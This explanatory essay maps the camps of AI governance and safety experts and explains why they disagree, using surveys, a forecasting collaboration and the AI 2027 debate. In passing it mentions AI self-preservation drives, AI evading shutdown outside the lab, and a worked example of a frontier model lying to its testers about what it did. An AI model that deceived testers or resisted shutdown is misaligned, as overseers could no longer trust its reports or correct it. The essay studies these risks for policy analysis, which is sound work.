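# How AI governance and safety experts divide and form coalitions over generative AI

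## The experts, their camps and what they are trying to oversee

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from very large amounts of data to produce text, images, computer code or, increasingly, actions such as booking a flight or running a program. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems, called frontier models. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use such systems, and the study of those things.

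People who work professionally on AI governance disagree about which harms matter most, how likely the worst ones are (surveys of AI researchers show a very wide range of answers), and whether to work with the companies, regulate them or stop them. Most legislators cannot judge a frontier model themselves, so they depend on advice. When their advisers contradict one another, governments may do less, or do it worse. The disagreement may also help by exposing errors that a united profession would have missed.

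No licence makes someone an expert on AI governance and safety, and the experts are not a fixed group whose views could be counted. The people journalists call and parliaments invite to testify include academics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, researchers inside the companies, staff of think tanks and non-profits, officials in bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and campaigners. Some hold two of these roles at once. They also disagree about who counts as an expert. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how research communities police who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and which venues confer status.

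### From near-term and long-term to the letters of 2023

The two best-known expert communities grew up apart, though *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both to technology ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering. The AI safety camp began with alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and its members worried about losing control of systems far more capable than any that then existed. The AI ethics camp studied systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces, and wrote about discrimination, surveillance, labour and accountability. It formed around principles such as fairness and transparency, and around two conferences, AIES and FAccT, which both started in 2018.

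In the late 2010s people called these the long-term and near-term agendas. The labels fitted badly even then. Someone can oppose facial recognition because of what it will do to politics in forty years, and many safety researchers came to expect a catastrophe soon. Still, an observer could treat the whole field as one community, as *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) did. It listed ethics, societal benefit and safety together among the community's policy projects, and judged that the community's credibility was unlikely to change radically.

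ChatGPT raised the stakes for experts by prompting governments to write rules. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) examines the first international efforts aimed at generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the UK's AI Safety Summit. Experts could now compete over whose list of risks went into the documents.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and so did Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research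 Institute (MIRI), did not sign either, and thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that the danger might require destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

Within days, the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter, which had cited their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models as support. They complained that the letter drew public attention to hypothetical powerful minds and passed over the harms companies were already causing to workers and to people subjected to biased systems. Yet their proposals overlapped with the letter's from the start. They endorsed some of its measures, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, and they wanted the law to force companies to disclose their training data. They objected to the way the letter described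 AI, which they thought did damage of its own by making the products sound more powerful than they were.

The second statement came in May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Its single sentence called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. This time company heads signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as did Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement was easy to sign because, unlike the March letter, it didn't ask the companies to do anything specific. It did, however, put the heads of three frontier companies on record about the danger of their own product.

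### The camps in late 2026

The number of camps depends on how one sorts them. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* sorts by motive, separating those who fear a distant disaster, those alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes do now, and those driven by revenue or national security. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, sorts by what people expect of the technology and borrows the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's three groups of accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Kate Gage counts six camps in *AI Factions*, a guide to American politics that she keeps updating. Five positions cover most of the people in policy debates, at least in the United States, where the divisions are clearest.

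Gebru and Bender are still the best-known people in AI ethics. The camp is less uniform than its opponents suppose, since its members disagree about whether generative AI has any decent use. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call the search for responsible use an untenable middle ground. They say they object to the systems, the companies and the governments in thrall to them, and consider users' personal ethics irrelevant. Others with the same worries favour bias audits of hiring software, which New York City already requires. Such audits only make sense if one expects employers to keep using the software.

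AI safety experts are openly split. One side works with or inside frontier companies, or funds such work. Gage puts Anthropic on this side, along with Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. They think it is better for cautious people to build the most capable systems than for only incautious people to do so. On the other side, Yudkowsky and MIRI want everyone to stop building them. The two sides clash over Anthropic, "hypocrite to some, best hope to others" in Gage's phrase, and in 2026 a new dispute arose over whether and how to slow frontier development. Both sides take seriously the possibility that AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about what to do next.

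A third group accepts that AI will transform society but denies that this puts it beyond the reach of ordinary institutions. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with more emphasis on the transformation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that the effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and that alignment is only one defence among many. They chart rival views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. AI chief executives share a corner with some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both expect raw capability to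 overwhelm institutions. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want the technology to fit them, are in the opposite corner. The chart favours the three researchers' own position, which takes both potential and bottlenecks seriously, but they seem right to group the chief executives with those critics.

Another camp advocates open models and fast development. An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the most vocal advocate of speed. In a passage of his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" quoted by Prospect magazine, he lists "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the concerns he attacks, apparently caring little which of the other camps he is criticizing. By Gage's count, he and his business partner Ben Horowitz have each backed this view with $25 million for Leading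 the Future, a network that spends on elections. However, people can support openness without supporting speed. Gage notes that Andreessen's firm uses "democratize AI" to mean open-source deregulation, while Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, uses it to mean public ownership and access.

Populist critics care more about who owns AI than about what it is. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" to pass some of the gains from automation to the workers it displaces. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory audits of algorithms, and Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, helped rally opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws. Gage treats the populists as a separate faction and describes a moratorium on new data centres as their main lever, though some of them think it is the wrong fight. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*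 argued in early 2026 that the left had largely refused to engage seriously with the subject, but some months later Gage was expecting many more progressive groups to join. Few populists are AI researchers, but they matter to the experts because they can bring voters.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh shows how rough these labels are. She is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and also has a post at Google DeepMind, so by affiliation she belongs with the safety researchers who work inside companies. She is best known for arguing that AI could bring about an existential catastrophe either through a single loss of control or gradually, as the harms that ethics researchers study wear down a society's ability to withstand shocks. Her argument combines a mechanism from ethics research with the worst case that concerns safety researchers, and *Studying People to Study AI* lists her among the scholars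 who work across both camps. Narayanan and Kapoor are also hard to classify. Tran places them among the skeptics who reject AI's revolutionary potential, but a year later they and Bommasani explicitly called advanced AI transformative.

Experts are harder to sort into camps because people use the word "safety" differently. Gage observes that it means extinction risk to one faction, bias and discrimination to another, and the protection of children to Donald Trump's base, while the industry's right-wing allies see it as a disguise for regulatory capture (companies writing the rules that bind them). Witnesses at a hearing on "AI safety" can therefore all be discussing different things. The camps are still real. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds the divide between ethics and safety in the research literature too, with evidence from networks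 of authors.

### Oversight capacity

Apart from the keenest accelerationists, nearly all of these experts want someone outside the AI companies to be able to check their work. Oversight capacity is the ability of governments and independent bodies to do this. It requires information about what developers are doing, the expertise to judge it, and the power to make them change it. A government can have any one of these without the other two.

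California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have provided some information, judgement and power. According to Tran's summary, it would have made developers of large models submit safety plans (information), undergo independent audits (judgement) and take legal liability for harms (power).

One can check for each part. For information, one can check whether any law obliges developers to report what they have built and what went wrong, and whether employees who speak up keep their jobs. Judgement requires staff who can test a model and, harder, some way of deciding whom to believe when qualified people contradict each other. For power, the test is whether an authority can fine a company or delay a release, and whether it ever has. Tran's complaint about the years after the pause letter is mainly about power. She says governments produced summits, statements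 and frameworks, but "little in the way of enforceable actions". She adds that AI spreads faster than bureaucracies can follow, which is a complaint about judgement as much as anything.

A government's capacity is different from how strict it is. A government has plenty of capacity if it could stop a release but allows it after careful review. It may have none even when its companies behave well out of goodwill or fear of bad press.

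Ulnicane would probably find this definition too narrow. She argues that the early international initiatives framed the whole issue as risk management, neglected the question of what the technology is for, and gave the public very little to do, a result she calls a "governance fix". Many in the ethics and populist camps would agree with her. The objection is fair, but a public that wanted to redirect AI development would still need this narrower capacity to know what the companies are doing and make them stop.

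### Epistemic communities and advocacy coalitions

Political scientists have two standard ideas about how experts come to influence policy, and these bear on different parts of oversight capacity. The first is the epistemic community. Haas (1992), introducing a journal issue on how states coordinate policy, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Members may come from any discipline. They share values, beliefs about what causes what, and a standard for weighing evidence, which they apply to a common policy project. Officials turn to such a network when they are uncertain, often after a shock, because its members can tell them how the problem works and sometimes what their own interests are.

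In Haas's whaling example, whale biologists, whaling industry managers and environmental lobbyists all tried to shape the rules, but only the biologists formed an epistemic community. His test is whether people would withdraw from the debate if the facts contradicted their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would, whereas an interest group would carry on. Haas also separates epistemic communities from professions. Economists share methods but not aims, so economics as a whole does not qualify, though the Keynesians might.

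By this standard, the people who study generative AI are not one epistemic community in 2026, whatever they looked like in 2020. The ethics and safety camps differ on values and causes, and often on what counts as evidence. Even the safety camp alone has trouble meeting Haas's last requirement, a common policy project, since some of its members are building the systems that others want to outlaw. Haas allows for intense internal debate, but he means debate that ends in a new consensus.

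An advocacy coalition is looser and more political. The standard definition, which the textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* takes from the political scientist Paul Sabatier, describes officials, interest-group leaders, researchers and others who share basic values, causal assumptions and perceptions of the problem, and who coordinate to a nontrivial degree over time. In this framework, which Sabatier and Christopher Weible explain in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007), beliefs come in three layers. Deep core beliefs, about human nature or the proper role of government, form in childhood and rarely change. Policy core beliefs apply them to a whole field of policy and are nearly as hard to change. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of one programme, and people will compromise on them. Around Lake Tahoe, for instance, people who wanted to develop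 the land and people who wanted to preserve it might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion was severe.

The two ideas differ on who belongs, and more sharply on how members respond to evidence. Haas expects experts to give way when the facts undermine them, whereas Sabatier and Weible expect people to filter the facts through what they already believe and to remember defeats better than victories. From this they derive the "devil shift", in which each side comes to see its opponents as less trustworthy, more wicked and more powerful than they probably are. The pattern is recognisable in what the ethics and safety camps write about each other. *Understanding policy stability and change* (2005), which followed Dutch policy on coastal flooding from 1945 to 2003, found the two ideas partly overlapping and partly rival but mostly complementary.

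Where an epistemic community exists, it mainly supplies judgement, giving a minister one answer about what a frontier model might do and a reason to trust it. Coalitions are better at producing the power to compel, because that requires legislation, and no group of researchers controls the votes to pass it. A divided field might therefore fail to supply a trusted judgement and still help to produce that power. Theory is discouraging about its chances of supplying the judgement. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, expects more cohesive communities to have more influence. *Activism by the AI Community* lists her conditions for persuading policymakers, which include having access to them, reaching them early, and being more cohesive and certain than competing coalitions.

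Theory is less informative about the second job, partly because the AI coalitions are young. Sabatier and Weible study policy change over a decade or more, and they distinguish nascent fields from mature ones, where agencies and interest groups have had specialist units for years. Four years after ChatGPT, generative AI is closer to nascent, and alliances that look fixed in 2026 may not last.

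## Why experts reach different conclusions

Two qualified people can study the same AI system and give a government opposite advice. They may disagree about the facts, such as how fast capabilities will grow or whether today's failures are a sign of worse ones to come. They may apply different standards of evidence, disagreeing about how probable a harm must be before anyone acts on it and whether a good argument counts when nobody has yet observed a case. Or their values may differ, especially about whose harms to address first. Each camp combines factual beliefs, standards of evidence and values, so knowing someone's camp reveals little about why they hold a particular view.

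### Four dimensions in place of near-term and long-term

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) criticize the labels "near-term" and "long-term," which researchers were using inconsistently, sometimes within one definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date and long-term ones by how advanced the AI would have to be. Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the single distinction with four, all matters of degree: whether a researcher studies current systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), immediate effects on society or effects far in the future (impacts), well-understood problems or speculative ones (certainty), and harms of every size or mainly the very largest (extremity).

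Separating capabilities from impacts creates a category for research that neither label covered, on the long-lasting effects of existing systems. One such effect is inequality that persists after the biased software that caused it is gone. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own research in this category, and Kasirzadeh's gradual route to catastrophe also starts with such effects.

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat how certain an impact is and how extreme it would be as motives for choosing a research topic. These motives conflict because the worst imaginable harms are mostly ones that nobody has seen. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, said that all else equal it was more interested in developments that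 would affect more people more deeply. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict is a central cause of the split between the camps.

The old labels also led people to answer arguments that their opponents had not made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

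Experts also differ in their values, independently of their forecasts. Some may think we owe more to people alive today than to future people, or that the worst off should take priority. A researcher with the second belief will probably study AI and social justice whatever they think about superintelligence. To learn how often disputes stem from values, one has to look at the arguments people make, because the four dimensions can't show it.

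### Forecasts divide podcast guests more than values do

In the September 2026 revision of *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several large language models to analyse what expert guests said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each opinion into a conclusion and its premises, which could be present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or evaluations. They then paired optimistic arguments on a topic with pessimistic ones by other speakers and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on another disagreement.

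Causal claims accounted for 40% of the root disagreements on existential risk and forecasts for 26%, both well above their shares of the premises. Present facts accounted for 19%, about half their share of the premises, and evaluations for 11%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled, illustrate the pattern. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AI the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine and says that an existential failure leaves no second chance.

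Forecasts accounted for even more of the root disagreements about jobs, at nearly half. By contrast, evaluations made up about a third of the disagreements about AI companions, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the right thing to measure.

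The models inferred unstated premises as well as recording stated ones, which reduces the risk of missing values that people left unspoken. More than 40% of the evaluations they recorded were unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them.

I would worry more about who is talking and how the study pairs them.

The podcast favours scientific and technical arguments, and the method compares only people who have taken positions on the same topic. It would mostly miss experts who think extinction is the wrong topic, though much of the quarrel over the 2023 pause letter was about whether it was the right one. The finding therefore fits the dispute between safety researchers and technical optimists better than the one between safety and ethics.

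### Tools, agents and what experts have read

Forecasts differ partly because experts picture different things when they think about advanced AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, of whom 111 responded. P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field added about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the work. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

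Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and said when, if ever, people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents also rated nine statements, which Field drew from earlier interviews with AI researchers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

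| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
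| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

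The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that its risks were overstated, that an off switch would work and that AGI should come sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have self-preservation drives and wanted more caution. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built.

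The 77% in the last row reflects less agreement than it appears to. Since 42% also agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, at least 19% of the sample must have endorsed both statements. The safety column apparently averages only seven people's answers, because every figure in it is a multiple of one-seventh, and most of the seven probably came from the one fellowship. The response rate was about 10%, so people who already cared about the subject may be overrepresented.

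Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of the term. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Scalable oversight refers to ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and 58% had at most heard of it. But 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a specialised topic in machine learning, so some of this unfamiliarity comes from asking specialists about topics outside their specialty.

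Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. However, the correlations are weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and found no statistically significant difference in their effects.

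In 2024, the research group AI Impacts published a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers. According to Field's summary, roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The survey is now useful mainly as a historical record. Field warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold, because the technology and opinions about it have changed so fast.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

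In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested whether a long and serious exchange would move sceptics of AI risk, as it should if they merely lacked information. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

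The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The participants read background material, debated on a forum and held regular one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

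Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that small convergence owed little to the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the result may not apply to a typical machine-learning researcher, but it is evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read the arguments.

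The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their conclusions. From about 250 ideas, the organisers chose several dozen, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would consider the long-run risk if it happened. The strongest crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, or a similar body would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

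Learning whether testers find dangerous abilities would close about 5% of the gap between the middle pair of opponents on this question. The sceptic, alias Blake, began at 0.2%, and the concerned participant, alias Yael, at 22.9%. If testers found the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, which would widen the gap. If testers found nothing, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. The pair's combined estimate of the chance that testers would find the abilities is 22%, and weighting the two outcomes by it shrinks the expected gap by about one percentage point. Most of the expected agreement comes from concerned participants lowering their estimates if testers find nothing. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake if testers found the abilities. The median sceptic would rise tenfold, to 1%, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

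Some popular talking points made no difference to the median person's estimate on either side, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before deployment. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

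The two sides were much closer about the distant future. Both gave powerful AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

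Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to different standards of evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and gave such arguments more weight. Both starting points are reasonable, and the first few years of data can't show which one fits. Short-term track records don't help much either. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups' dates were too late, and a better forecast about mathematics is weak evidence of better judgment about extinction.

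### AI 2027 and AI as normal technology

A better-known dispute is similar. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. That July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They published their findings that November in a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

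The two teams disagree about whether "strong AGI" will arrive within a decade, and about what would follow its arrival. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and accept that the normal-technology view will have failed if it comes within a decade.

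Experts disagree mainly about what limits AI progress. The AI 2027 team expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. In November 2025, the three authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than their April estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe anyone can build strong AGI inside a laboratory. They think it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the speed of development however capable the software became.

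Experts disagree about how well benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, measure real work. Narayanan and Kapoor, like AI 2027, expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. But they think the tests are poor measures of real work, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and it treats tests of AI research skills as important evidence of how close automation is.

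Experts also disagree about how quickly organisations will adopt advanced AI. The normal-technology view is that they will take a long time, perhaps decades, to hand it important work, partly because they worry about safety. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, rejects this. If the reply is right, institutions may not have the years to adapt that the normal-technology view assumes.

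Both teams say that alignment is unsolved and should not be the only defence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to provide much of the protection. AI 2027 agrees for weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The two teams would probably give similar advice about a mediocre chatbot but quite different advice about a system that outperformed its own engineers.

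The teams also disagree about what a government should do about a danger that nobody has yet observed. The AI Futures Project objects to labeling some dangers "speculative risk" and then giving them low priority. Better benchmarks can't settle this disagreement, because it isn't about forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a middle ground with AI 2027 is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

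The dispute over what limits progress may be testable. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, that is, if it automates the research that improves AI. When Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation in November 2026, they made measuring progress towards this a priority. They observe that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In an early test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

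The same essay uses medicine to illustrate the "missing quadrant", the part of the chart where Kapoor and colleagues place themselves. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. A doubter replies that clinical trials take years, whatever AI does for drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but think the doubter should also ask whether testing could become faster without becoming less safe. This is a useful way to plan for AI if bottlenecks persist. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could answer that strong AGI would overcome many of them, so the quadrant appeals mainly to people who have already taken a side on the main disagreement.

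### One deceptive model, two recommendations

Suppose testers catch a frontier model lying to them about what it has done. Kokotajlo has described real cases of this kind, and Prospect quotes him as "pretty sure" that the models knew what they were saying was false. Two experts, Ruth and Tom, read the test report and accept all of it. A minister asks them whether to delay the model's release by six months for outside testing.

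Before the report, Ruth put the chance that this line of models would lead to a catastrophe at 10%, and Tom put it at 0.1%. These estimates are their priors. Suppose they agree that such lying is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, both should multiply their odds by three. Ruth's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance, and Tom's go from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3%. Although they responded identically to the same evidence, the gap between their estimates has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 25.

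To turn a probability into advice, Ruth and Tom need a threshold for action. A delay is justified if the probability of catastrophe, times the share of that risk the delay would remove, times the harm of the catastrophe, exceeds the harm of the delay. If the catastrophe would be 100 times as harmful as the delay, and the delay would remove a fifth of the risk, the threshold is 1 ÷ (100 × 0.2), or 5%. Ruth recommends the delay because her probability is above 5%, and Tom recommends release because his is below it.

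They could also have reached their conclusions by using different thresholds. Someone who wants the state to restrain a company only when harm is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might consider the catastrophe 10,000 times as bad as the delay, which lowers the threshold to 0.05%.

| Estimate after the report | Threshold 50% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 0.05% |
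|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 25% | Release | Delay | Delay |
| Tom, 0.3% | Release | Release | Delay |

So Tom may favour a delay and Ruth may oppose it, even though he thinks her estimate is absurd and she thinks the danger is grave. One sceptic in the forecasting study said policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". But caution also harms people. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Anyone who expects a model to save lives should therefore set a higher threshold for delaying it.

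Tom might also reject the factor of three. If he thinks a harmless model trained on human writing would lie to testers just as often, the report is no evidence of catastrophe, and he stays at 0.1%. Researchers can investigate this, for example by checking whether the lying gets worse as models become more capable. If Tom does accept the factor, four independent findings of equal strength would take him to 7.5%, past the 5% threshold, and Ruth to 90%. They would then give the same advice but still disagree widely about the danger. Real findings are rarely independent, though, because testers use similar methods on similar models.

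A third expert might find the calculation irrelevant. Bender and Muldowney argue that people's real unmet needs don't show that a product is beneficial or worth its downsides. Someone with their priorities would ask who bears those downsides, which a formula for total harm leaves out. She might well support Ruth's six-month delay, but she would want the testers to spend it finding out whom the model already harms, while Ruth would want them to find out why it lied.

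## How separate the research communities are

Ruth and the third expert would use the same six months differently. Researchers who differ in this way tend to train in different disciplines, attend different meetings and depend on different funders. Their difference of opinion therefore also affects whom they know, even though they could share a laboratory and learn from each other.

### Training, meetings and money

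When an AI system does harm, safety researchers typically suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to suspect that it has absorbed and spread old inequalities. The safety view comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky by way of a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated their fears as five engineering problems. The ethics view comes from critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, traces the disagreement to functionalism and constructivism. Functionalist tests score a model in isolation, while constructivists ask how people and institutions give its outputs meaning.

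The camps built institutions at about the same time. According to *Activism by the AI Community*, researchers concerned with safe and beneficial AI met in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Centre for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group, opened in August 2016, and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, opened in November 2017. When *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* described the field in 2021, safety researchers had no equivalent of the AIES and FAccT conferences and still met in workshops at the big machine-learning conferences. In July 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone.

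Much of the safety community formed on the internet. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces its growth through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Each step introduces the student to more people who share this worry, and presumably to few who would question it.

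Ahmed and colleagues call the result an epistemic community, but they use the term more loosely than Haas did, to mean people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, whether or not they have a common policy project. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses their ethnography to warn that a shared mistake could go unchallenged, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and a fairly small group has a lot of influence on policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

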